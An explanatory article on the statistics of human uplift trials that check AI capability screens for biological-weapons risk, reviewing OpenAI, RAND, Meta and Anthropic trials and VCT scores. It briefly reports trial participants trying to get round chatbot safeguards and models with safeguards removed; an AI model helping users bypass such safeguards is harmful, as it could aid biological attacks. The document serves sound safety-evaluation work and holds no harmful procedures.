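# Statistical power and noise in human uplift trials used to check automated AI capability tests

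## What uplift trials measure and how capability screens are checked against them

A human uplift trial compares people's performance on a task with and without access to an AI system. "Uplift" is the difference the AI makes. The organisers usually assign participants to the two groups at random and let the group without the AI use ordinary tools such as a search engine. Researchers have run such trials on programming, legal work and customer service. In AI safety, the main question is whether a model would help someone do serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon.

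A capability screen is an inexpensive automated test that a developer uses to decide whether a model needs closer study. It is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, which the model takes on its own.

Developers would like a model's score on the screen to predict what a trial would find. Researchers check this by taking trial results as correct (the "ground truth", or "reference standard" in medicine) and testing whether models that score higher on the screen also help people more. This check depends on the trial being accurate. A small trial can easily miss a large effect, and a correct warning from the screen will then look like a false alarm.

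### Why developers want a substitute for trials

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every uplift study include three conditions on the same task: people alone, people with the model, and the model alone. The model-only condition is in effect a capability screen built from the trial's task. If the model does well alone but its users do badly, that suggests a problem in how people use it. Most capability screens use different tasks from the trials, so a gap between score and uplift could come from the difference in tasks, the users or chance.

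Uplift trials are slow. A researcher writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes helping to run a 2025 laboratory trial with the research group Active Site. The trial lasted eight weeks and took a team of four more than a year in all, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a much shorter timetable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, got access to OpenAI's model on October 26, 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI released the model on November 17, about three weeks after SecureBio got access, which was too soon for a trial like Active Site's to be completed.

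An uplift trial does not necessarily cost more than a benchmark. METR puts the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million to build one well-known virology benchmark and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench. But a developer can run a finished benchmark on every later model, whereas each new trial needs new people. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, and one recalled reviewers asking why a study had not tried some other model, as if the researchers could easily run it again.

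There are two proposals for combining the instruments. METR's essay suggests in-depth trials about twice a year, with benchmarks covering the releases in between and each trial serving to validate them. This assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which is not true of a model whose weights anyone can download. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

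Here U is the uplift that a trial measured, each BM is the model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight estimated from past trials. With these weights, researchers can forecast a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and run human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is alarming.

Data for this comparison are scarce. Each model in each trial adds one data point, and the paper's review of public studies has nine entries, spread over several tasks. Random error in the measured uplift also makes its correlation with benchmark scores look weaker than it is, an effect called attenuation.

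### Biology benchmarks stop ruling out risk

For some years developers could manage without this validation. If a model did worse than experts on questions about laboratory biology, that was decent evidence that it could not coach a novice through the work. But a high score did not settle whether it could.

The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio built to measure practical virology knowledge, especially the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It has 322 questions, some with images. A typical question describes a laboratory situation and lists several statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%.

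In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), according to METR. Scores have kept rising since. In April 2026, SecureBio measured a score of 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than any expert who took the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on VCT in SecureBio's testing, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

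A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the top that it no longer separates one model from another. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice benchmarks on biological risk saturated quickly, with VCT an exception at the time. A score of 61% on VCT leaves room for improvement, so the benchmark can still rank models. However, it can no longer be used to rule out dangerous capabilities, because frontier models now score far above the experts.

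OpenAI ran four screens of laboratory knowledge on GPT-6 Astra and set most of the thresholds at the score of an 80th-percentile expert. On VCT, the threshold was 31% and the model scored 55.78%. The model passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three screens because they may be saturated. OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in biology as a precaution, but said that further laboratory uplift studies might change that conclusion.

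One of the three passes depended on counting refusals as correct. On a 60-question test of tacit knowledge (the kind people pick up only by doing the work), the model answered 63.33% correctly, below the 80% threshold. Counting its many refusals as correct raised the score to 90%. SecureBio leaves refusals out of the calculation, so two screens with the same questions can give the same model different scores.

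None of these scores measures what a person could do with the model's help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another high-scoring model, describes VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. To measure that, researchers need to observe people doing tasks, and their results are subject to the statistical limits of small samples.

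### An invented trial

Suppose a trial gives an AI system to 50 people and withholds it from 50 others. The true chance of success is 10% without the AI and 20% with it. Suppose also that the results match these rates exactly, so 5 people succeed without the AI and 10 succeed with it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate without AI (the base rate) | 5/50 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
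| Success rate with AI | 10/50 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| Risk difference | 20% − 10% | 10 points | −4 to 24 points |
| Risk ratio | 20% ÷ 10% | 2.0 | 0.74 to 5.4 |
| Odds ratio | (10/40) ÷ (5/45) | 2.25 | 0.71 to 7.1 |

The risk difference is the gap between the success rates with and without AI, and the risk ratio is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it. "Risk" is a term from medicine and here means the chance of success. The odds ratio is calculated like the risk ratio but uses odds, which are successes divided by failures. It is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but further from 1 when success is common, so reading it as a risk ratio then overstates the effect.

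The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that is due to chance. For the risk difference it is

√(0.10 × 0.90/50 + 0.20 × 0.80/50) ≈ 0.071,

or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated trials. Here it extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −4 to 24 points. These results are compatible with an AI that does slight harm to people's chances and with one that more than triples them.

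The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the AI made no difference. A standard chi-squared test gives 0.16. Fisher's exact test, which many researchers prefer for small counts, gives 0.26. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, so this trial would show no significant effect, although the AI doubled the success rate and chance did not skew the result towards either group.

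Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. If AI access doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 50 people in each group has about 30% power with the chi-squared test and about 19% with Fisher's exact test. In about one in ten such trials, the group with the AI would do no better than the group without it.

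In a trial this small, the runs that detect a doubling of the success rate usually overestimate it. If 5 people succeed without the AI, at least 13 must succeed with it for the chi-squared test to give a significant result, which is a risk ratio of 2.6.

A trial's power depends on the effect size and the base rate. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm and ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, giving a fivefold improvement as an example. The invented trial easily meets that standard if the AI raises success from 10% to 50%, but its power is only about 38% if the AI raises success from 2% to 10%, which is also a fivefold improvement. They also recommend equivalence tests for non-significant results, which check whether the data exclude every effect large enough to matter. The invented trial would fail such a test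 for any limit below about 20 percentage points.

Vaccaro and colleagues divide performance with AI by performance without it, so the ratio is infinite when nobody succeeds without AI. They interpret this as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked, which deserves the highest scrutiny. In a small trial with a low base rate, it may be only weak evidence of that. If the true base rate is 2%, a group of 50 has no successes in 36% of trials. Even if the AI were useless, about 23% of trials with two groups of 50 would produce an infinite ratio by chance.

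### Noise and bias

All the uncertainty in the invented trial is random noise, so the error would differ each time the trial was run, sometimes upward and sometimes downward. A larger sample reduces this noise, but slowly. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, so halving it takes four times as many people.

Bias pushes every repetition of a trial in the same direction, so a larger sample does not reduce it. If one in five members of the group without AI secretly use it, and their success rate rises to 20%, the rate for the whole group rises to 12% and the expected gap falls from 10 points to 8. With 5,000 people in each group, the confidence interval would run from about 6.6 to 9.4 points, a narrow range that excludes the true effect of 10 points. Such cheating is plausible. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed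 expects more of it in these studies than in drug trials, where the control group probably cannot get the drug.

Screens are less noisy than trials. SecureBio reported a VCT score of 52.0% for GPT-5.5, with a margin of 0.3 points, after at least ten runs. That margin covers variation between runs of the same questions. If the 322 questions are treated as a sample of all the questions SecureBio might have written, the standard error is nearer 3 points, which is still less than half that of the invented trial. When a precise screen and a noisy trial disagree, the trial's real participants and realistic task are good reasons to expect less bias from it, but they don't reduce its noise.

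Practitioners have written more about bias than about noise. Paskov and colleagues sort the problems their interviewees raised into three kinds of validity. They leave out a fourth standard kind, which concerns statistical estimation, because the problems fell under the other three.

### Four sources of trouble

The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had sample sizes from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, so the invented trial is close to typical. The public studies of harmful uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed are smaller. Four of the nine entries give no sample size. The others had 24, 30, 62 and 100 participants and, in one case, 15 teams, and several split their samples among three or four groups.

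Participants also differ in skill, both at the task and at using AI. Random assignment balances skill only on average, so in a group of ten, one unusually able person can shift the result. When the outcome is a graded score, a wide spread of ability also raises the standard error. Skill can also bias the result if participants are more or less skilled than the people they are meant to represent. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete newcomer to generative AI would probably show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning the tools. METR notes that 40% of participants in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them troubleshoot.

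Then there are proxy end-points: measurable outcomes, such as a graded plan, that stand in for the real outcome of concern. Nobody can ethically run the real task, so some proxy is unavoidable. Graders who disagree add noise, but the larger worry is bias, since a plan that reads well may not work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest validating proxies by checking how well uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on another. Their worked protocol accepts a correlation of 0.25, which seems too lenient, because a proxy at that level would share only about 6% of its variation with the target. (The main text of the paper asks for an R² above 0.25, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5.)

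Short and long trials have different problems. A short trial stops people who would have succeeded a week later, which lowers the success rates and makes any ratio between them less stable. It also provides little evidence about an attacker with months to work, or about the tools that others may build around a model after its release. In a longer trial, participants have more chances to share what they learn, and the AI may change. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model chosen for a study had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

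## Two 2024 trials of written attack plans, by OpenAI and RAND

The first two public trials of AI help with biological attacks appeared within a week of each other in January 2024. OpenAI ran one, and RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran the other. An earlier classroom exercise had no control group, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

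Neither trial found a statistically significant benefit from AI, and many readers took this to mean there was none. A forum post about OpenAI's trial was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. RAND itself concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024) quotes this conclusion in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and thinks it may be overstated.

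OpenAI tested GPT-4 and RAND tested two models from the summer of 2023, all of which are now outdated. In 2025 RAND published the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, where Brent and McKelvey argued that models could already guide motivated users. But the statistical problems of the two trials recur in later ones.

| | OpenAI | RAND |
|---|---|---|
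| Participants | 50 experts and 50 students | 45 researchers in teams of three |
| Main comparison | 25 people with AI and 25 without, in each cohort | 8 teams with AI and 4 without |
| Time limit | One session of 5 hours | 7 weeks, up to 80 hours per person |
| Written work | Answers to five separate tasks | One operational plan per team |
| Main scale | Accuracy, 1 to 10 | Viability, 1 to 9 |
| Average difference with AI | +0.88 (experts), +0.25 (students) | −0.22 |

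### OpenAI's results and the correction for multiple comparisons

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which experts and students worked alone. The experts had PhDs in biology and laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, OpenAI randomly gave half the participants GPT-4 and internet access and the other half internet access only. Everyone did the same five tasks, in random order.

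Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants how hard they found each task. With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students, and average completeness rose by 0.82 points among experts and 0.41 among students. OpenAI saw no clear effect on innovation, time taken or reported difficulty, and it suspected that some of the gain in completeness came from the model's tendency to produce long answers.

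To judge these differences, OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test, which looks only for improvement, on each measure, for each task and in each cohort. That makes 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 tests. With so many, some are likely to look significant by luck. If GPT-4 made no difference and the tests were independent, about 2.5 of the 50 would have a p-value below 0.05 on average, and the probability of at least one would be

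1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

A correction for multiple comparisons makes each test stricter to limit false positives. OpenAI used the simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive across those tests at or below 5%. The threshold is 0.05/50 = 0.001 when correcting for all 50 tests, and 0.05/5 = 0.01 when correcting only for the five tasks within a single measure and cohort.

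None of the differences was significant after the correction. But OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and not applied the correction. The footnote presumably refers to the experts, since a gain of 0.25 points would be significant in groups of 25 only if participants' scores were very similar.

The correction greatly reduces statistical power. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold has 80% power to detect a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of individual scores). At a threshold of 0.001, the same test would detect that gain only about a quarter of the time, and 80% power would require a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations.

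### Whether the correction was appropriate

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He said it is meant for studies in which a researcher tries many unrelated comparisons and reports whichever one is significant. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether access to the model makes people more accurate, and a single test on total accuracy would have answered it. That test gave a significant result.

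The case for the correction is that OpenAI listed five outcome measures and did not name one as primary. If completeness had improved and accuracy had not, readers might now regard completeness as the obvious test. The trial also had two cohorts, so there would have been two chances to find a significant result even if accuracy had been the only measure. Adjusting for those two would set the threshold at 0.025, and it is unclear from OpenAI's footnote whether the experts' result would meet it.

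Marcus seems to be right on the main question. Correcting for 50 tests makes sense when claiming that GPT-4 helped with a particular task, but it is far too strict for testing whether GPT-4 helped overall. This is particularly true because the tests overlap. The same people did every task, and the graders scored the same answers for accuracy and completeness. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when results tend to rise and fall together.

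Some of his other arguments are weaker. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, and on all five tasks more experts reached that mark with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain more capable experts, it would tend to lead on every task. If ability alone decided the outcome, the chance of that group leading on all five would be 1 in 2.

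Marcus also singled out one task on which 4 of 25 experts reached the mark with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it. The risk ratio is 4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 33, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.35. A correction for multiple comparisons is meant to guard against choosing the most striking of several tasks after seeing the results.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05. This doesn't settle the dispute, because OpenAI, like Vaccaro and colleagues, thought that missing a danger could be worse than raising a false alarm, which argues for a looser threshold. The guidelines also favour estimates with confidence intervals over verdicts of "significant" or "not significant". That approach is better for OpenAI's trial, because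 the correction doesn't change the best estimate of the experts' gain, which is 0.88 points.

### RAND's teams as the unit of analysis

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial with a very different design. Teams of three, called cells, played malicious actors, and each cell wrote an operational plan for one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one ordinary cell had only the internet, one also had a model that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B.

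*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, lists the RAND trial's sample size as 45 and describes OpenAI's sample of 100 as more than twice as large. RAND had 45 participants, but it assigned them to conditions in whole cells of three, and each cell produced one plan with one score. Because the members of a cell shared their ideas, mistakes and result, each cell provides only one observation, for a total of 15. Three of these were extra cells with unusual mixes of skills, all with AI access, which left 12 for the main comparison, eight with AI and four without.

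RAND published every cell's score, so readers can check how much the choice of unit matters. The average viability score was 3.30 with AI and 3.52 without it, a difference of −0.22 points. Treating the 12 cells as the units gives a standard error of 0.46 and a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 0.8. Giving each of the 36 members their cell's score and analysing them as separate people would narrow the interval to between −0.7 and 0.3. The same data would then seem to rule out a gain of half a point.

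The same applies to other trials with teams. In Meta's trial of Llama 3, reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), pairs of people had six hours to write a plan, and the pair is the unit. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to match the unit of randomisation to the way participants affect one another. RAND and Meta did this by randomising teams, but each additional unit then requires two or three more people.

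With four cells in the control group, one unusual cell can change the result. The internet-only cell in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise, and it had the lowest score of the four. Without that cell, the difference between the groups would be −0.40 points instead of −0.22. Comparing cells only within their own scenario removes differences in difficulty between scenarios, but it leaves only four differences to average, and the interval widens to between −1.4 and 1.0.

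The three extra cells all worked on the third scenario, where five cells had AI access. Two cells with little knowledge of biology or language models scored 1.25 and 2.12. The two ordinary cells scored 2.37 and 3.24, and a cell of people highly experienced with language models scored 5.24. RAND found that this last cell's score came mainly from careful reading of the scientific literature, not from skill with the model. Mouton and colleagues concluded that team composition was probably a much greater source of variation than AI access.

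Trials can largely remove the noise from differences in skill by comparing each participant's work with and without the model. In the trial that Gupta and colleagues ran for Amazon, some participants wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. But no group revised its plans without the model, so the comparison cannot separate the model's help from the benefit of a second day's work.

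### Disagreement between graders

A written plan has no objective score, so these trials also depend on the people who grade it. Suppose that k graders score each plan independently. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the plan's average score is then

σ²ₚ + σ²ₘ/k,

where σₚ is the standard deviation of true quality between plans and σₘ is the standard deviation of a single grader's error. For illustration, let σₚ be 0.8 points and σₘ 1.0 point. With one grader per plan, scores would have a standard deviation of 1.28 points, and with four graders 0.94. The trial with one grader would need nearly twice as many teams to be equally precise. However many graders there are, the figure cannot fall below 0.8, because the plans themselves differ.

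RAND had eight graders, four for biology and four for security. Each gave a feasibility score in their own field, and RAND combined the two averages into the viability score by taking the square root of their product. A plan that is strong in one field and weak in the other scores lower this way than with an ordinary average. One cell with AI scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37 instead of 2.88.

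The graders first scored the plans separately and then met for two days. For each plan, the graders with the lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, and everyone then submitted a final score. The meeting lowered scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the difference between the groups with and without AI. A shift that applies equally to both groups doesn't affect the comparison, but the highest-scoring cell, with 5.24, finished late and its plan didn't go through this process. Taking half a point off its score would put it below the best ordinary cell, which scored 5.11.

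Discussion can correct an obvious misreading, but it also makes the scores less independent. If one grader persuades the others of a mistaken view, their scores will agree and still be wrong. The scores from before the meeting are therefore a better measure of grader noise. Mouton and colleagues say that the graders already agreed on most plans before the meeting, so grader noise was probably a smaller problem for RAND than the differences between teams.

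In OpenAI's trial, one expert graded the answers against a detailed rubric, a second confirmed the scores, and a model checked them again. The experts did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4, which protects against bias in GPT-4's favour. But the second expert checked existing scores instead of grading independently, so the experts' agreement is weak evidence of how noisy the scores are.

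The rubric probably also added noise. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it. Walsh notes that someone who made one early mistake could score about as low as someone who knew almost nothing. The rule makes sense because a real attempt would also fail at that point, but it lets one mistake change a score by several points. Mouton and colleagues suggested dividing the grading into narrower criteria. Gupta and colleagues later did so, with graders who did not know which group a plan came from and who scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage separately.

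### Refusals

The gain among OpenAI's experts and the slight loss among RAND's teams are not directly comparable, because OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, whereas RAND's teams used models with their safeguards in place. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. LLM B refused less often, but getting round its safeguards and checking its answers took time. RAND therefore measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards, while OpenAI's trial with experts measured something closer to the model's underlying ability.

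RAND's result is more relevant to an attacker who uses a public chatbot and cannot get round its safeguards. OpenAI's is more relevant to an attacker who can get round them, or who has an open model with the safeguards removed. A trial used to check a capability screen should use the same version of the model as the screen. If a version without refusals scores high on the screen and a trial of the public version finds no uplift, both results may be correct.

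Comparing students with experts within OpenAI's trial raises a similar problem, because the students used the standard GPT-4 and the experts used a less restricted version. A simple text search found a refusal or a technical error in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts'. OpenAI also noticed students spending a lot of time trying to get around the safeguards. The experts' larger gain could therefore reflect their knowledge of biology, their less restricted model or chance.

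OpenAI's next trial addressed this. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it randomly assigned experts and novices to the internet, GPT-4o or a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. Comparing the two versions within one cohort shows the effect of refusals. But adding a third group leaves fewer people in each of the others unless the trial recruits more participants.

### What the null results could exclude

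RAND's p-value was 0.64, but its confidence interval, from −1.2 to 0.8, is much more informative. Adding the upper limit of 0.8 points to the internet-only average of 3.52 gives 4.3, which on RAND's scale is a plan with multiple flaws. A satisfactory plan needed at least a 7, so the trial is fairly good evidence that these models, with their safeguards, did not raise the average team's plan to that standard.

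The result is much weaker evidence about either model alone. With only four cells for each, the interval for LLM A runs from −1.8 to 2.0 points. The result also concerns the average, and eight plans provide little evidence about whether AI access occasionally produces one very good plan, which may matter more for a safety assessment.

Mouton and colleagues state that their sample could detect a change of about 1.0 point, but that is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant. If the true effect were 1.0 point, and scores varied as much as they did in this trial, a trial of this size would detect it only about half the time. 80% power would require a true effect of about 1.4 points. They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many cells. Judging by the published scores, it would take about 16 times as many for an observed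 difference of that size to be just significant, and more than 30 times as many to detect a true effect of that size with 80% power.

If the footnote on total accuracy in OpenAI's trial refers to the experts and to the same one-sided test, it puts limits on the experts' confidence interval. With 25 people in each group, a significant result at 0.05 requires a difference of at least 1.68 standard errors. The standard error was therefore at most 0.88/1.68 ≈ 0.52 points, and the 95% confidence interval lies within −0.2 to 1.9. The trial could exclude an average gain of more than about two points among experts but not a gain of 1 point, and the result is some evidence of a gain. If the students' standard error was also 0.52 points, their interval would be about −0.8 to 1.3.

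OpenAI described its finding as "at most a mild uplift". "Mild" fits the estimate of 0.88 points better than it fits the top of the interval, and OpenAI acknowledged that it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous. If a capability screen had flagged GPT-4 in 2023, neither trial would have justified calling the warning a false alarm.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, asks developers to make clear what a small uplift study does and does not have the power to show. Meta mentioned a power analysis for its Llama 3 trial and reported no significant uplift. To interpret that result, a reader needs the effect size the analysis assumed and an interval for the effect Meta observed.

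Developers still sometimes draw overconfident conclusions from null results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small 2026 trial in which novices wrote plans with either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not significant, and one outlier strongly influenced it. The developers nevertheless concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. A comparison between two models cannot establish that, because both might help equally. Low scores in both groups would be better evidence, but the small sample may have missed the few people whom the models would help most.

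## Anthropic's trials of bioweapons planning, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also run trials in which people write plans. Unlike OpenAI in 2024, it has stated how large an uplift would worry it. It reports the trials in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta had run trials in 2024, but those tested older models.

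In the trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, novices had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

Later in 2025, Anthropic gave PhD-level experts a more specialised task for its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, which was to write a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic used the same kind of task in 2026 to test Claude Mythos Preview. The rubric lists 18 possible "critical failures", each of which would ruin the procedure. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran a small trial with chemists.

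| Model and date | Participants | People with / without the model | Time | Result | Uplift ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Novices | 8–10 / 8–10 | Up to 2 days | 63% ± 13%, against 25% ± 13% | 2.53 | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 |
| Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Novices | 8–10 / 8–10 | Up to 2 days | 42% ± 11%, against 25% ± 13% | 1.70 | As for Opus 4 |
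| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | PhD-level experts | 10 / 11 | 16 hours over 4 days | 66.8%, against about 34%; 5.8 critical failures | 1.97 | Ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | PhD-level biologists | 12 / 6 | 16 hours over 3 days | 4.3 critical failures | – | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | PhD chemists | 7 / 3 | – | "Significant uplift" | – | – |

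The uplift ratio is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. (The 34% for the Opus 4.5 control group comes from dividing 66.8% by 1.97.) The uplift ratio is not a risk ratio, because a score of 63% is a mark on a rubric, not a 63% chance of success. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial had at least one critical failure, so if success requires having none, the success rate was zero in every group.

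### The uncertainty of a ratio

Both averages in an uplift ratio contain random error. If x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the average scores with and without the model, and SE₁ and SE₀ are their standard errors, the standard error of the ratio R = x̄₁/x̄₀ is approximately

SE(R) ≈ R × √[(SE₁/x̄₁)² + (SE₀/x̄₀)²].

The ratio's uncertainty depends on the size of each group's standard error relative to that group's average, so an error of a given size affects the ratio more when it is in the lower-scoring group. In the Opus 4 trial, if the model group had scored 5 points higher or lower, the ratio would have been 2.7 or 2.3, while the same changes in the control group's score would have made it 2.1 or 3.15. As the control average approaches zero, the ratio can take almost any value.

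To calculate a confidence interval for Opus 4, one has to know what "± 13%" means, and the card's text does not define it. Suppose it is the standard deviation of individual scores, with nine people in each group. The standard error of each average is then 13/√9 ≈ 4.3 points, and

SE(R) ≈ 2.53 × √[(4.3/63)² + (4.3/25)²] ≈ 2.53 × 0.187 ≈ 0.47.

The uncertainty in a ratio usually extends further above the estimate than below it, so statisticians usually calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale and convert it back. This gives 2.53 × e^(±1.96 × 0.187), or about 1.8 to 3.6. Two other ways to interpret the margin give wider intervals.

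| Meaning of "± 13%" | Standard error of each average | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation, with nine people per group | 4.3 points | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| A 95% margin of error | 6.6 points | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| One standard error | 13 points | 0.8 to 7.6 |

The widest interval is probably wrong. A standard error of 13 points among nine people implies a standard deviation of 39 points. With an average of 25%, that could happen only if nearly everyone in the control group scored close to 0 or 100. The other two readings are plausible.

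These intervals are approximate and tend to be too short at the upper end. Fieller's method, a more exact calculation for ratios, gives an interval of 1.6 to 5.4 instead of 1.4 to 4.4. If the margin were one standard error, the method would give no upper limit, because the control average would not differ significantly from zero.

On every reading, 2.8 lies inside the interval, so the trial couldn't establish whether Opus 4 was above or below the level Anthropic considered acceptable. Anthropic likewise described the result as too close to that level to rule out the need for its stricter "ASL-3" protections, and applied them as a precaution. These protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain such weapons.

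Sonnet 4 is a clearer case, though not entirely so. Its interval is 1.2 to 2.5 if the margins are standard deviations and 0.95 to 3.0 if they are 95% margins of error. Anthropic decided Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter protections, but it also had results from automated tests and experts who had questioned the model.

On the standard deviation reading, about 86% of the variance in the Opus 4 calculation, measured on the logarithmic scale, comes from the control group. A trial meant to estimate a ratio should therefore put more people in the control group than in the group with the model. If scores vary equally in both groups, the best split equals the ratio, so researchers who expect a ratio of 2.5 should have 2.5 people without the model for each person with it. Anthropic's 2026 trials did the reverse, with 6 controls to 12 people using Mythos Preview and 3 controls to 7 chemists using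 Mythos 5. This split makes sense for learning what people do with a new model, but it gives a poor estimate of uplift.

The estimated uplift in the Mythos Preview trial depends on which reported control score is correct. One secondary review gives average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of 1.7. *Section 2*, a reader's summary of the same system card, gives the control average as 0.27, which would make the ratio 2.4. The card's text describes the result in critical failures and doesn't settle which figure is right. The review also counts 33 participants, but the card's text shows that these were 28 people and five runs in which the model worked alone.

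Even so, the model probably helped. Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, though it gives no p-value. A small trial can give good evidence that an effect exists but leave its size very uncertain.

### Thresholds stated as ratios

A threshold stated as a ratio can also be impossible to reach when scores have a maximum. A ratio of 5 is possible only if the control group averages 20% or less. The control group in the Opus 4 trial averaged 25%, so even if everyone with the model had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been only 4, below the upper threshold of 5. Anthropic gave an alternative, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, it was also impossible to reach, since the largest possible difference was 0.75.

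The lower threshold of 2.8 required an average score of about 70% with the model. This was attainable, but the required score depended on the control group's average, which nobody knew before the trial. If the controls had averaged only 20%, a score of 56% with the model would have been enough.

The ratio also depends on how many easy points the rubric contains. Suppose Deloitte had added items worth another 25 points to a 100-point rubric, and everyone had got them right. The averages would have become 50/125 and 88/125, and the ratio would have dropped from 2.5 to 1.8 with no change in anyone's plan. The difference in scores would also have shrunk, from 38 percentage points to 30, but by a smaller proportion, which is a reason to report it as well as the ratio.

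Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic decided that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of increasing capability. The ratio was 1.97. It would have reached 2 if the average score with the model had been about 67.8% instead of 66.8%, a difference of roughly one point on the 96-point rubric that Anthropic later described for this task. The average would have risen that much if one of the ten participants had scored about ten points more.

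The text of the card gives no margin of error for this trial. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would be about 1.5 to 2.5, and with a standard deviation of 20 points it would be 1.3 to 2.9. The interval would exclude 2 only if the standard deviation were below 0.8 points, meaning that participants all scored almost the same. The trial therefore could not distinguish a ratio just below 2 from one well above it. However, Anthropic called the thresholds highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, and it did not base its decision on this trial alone.

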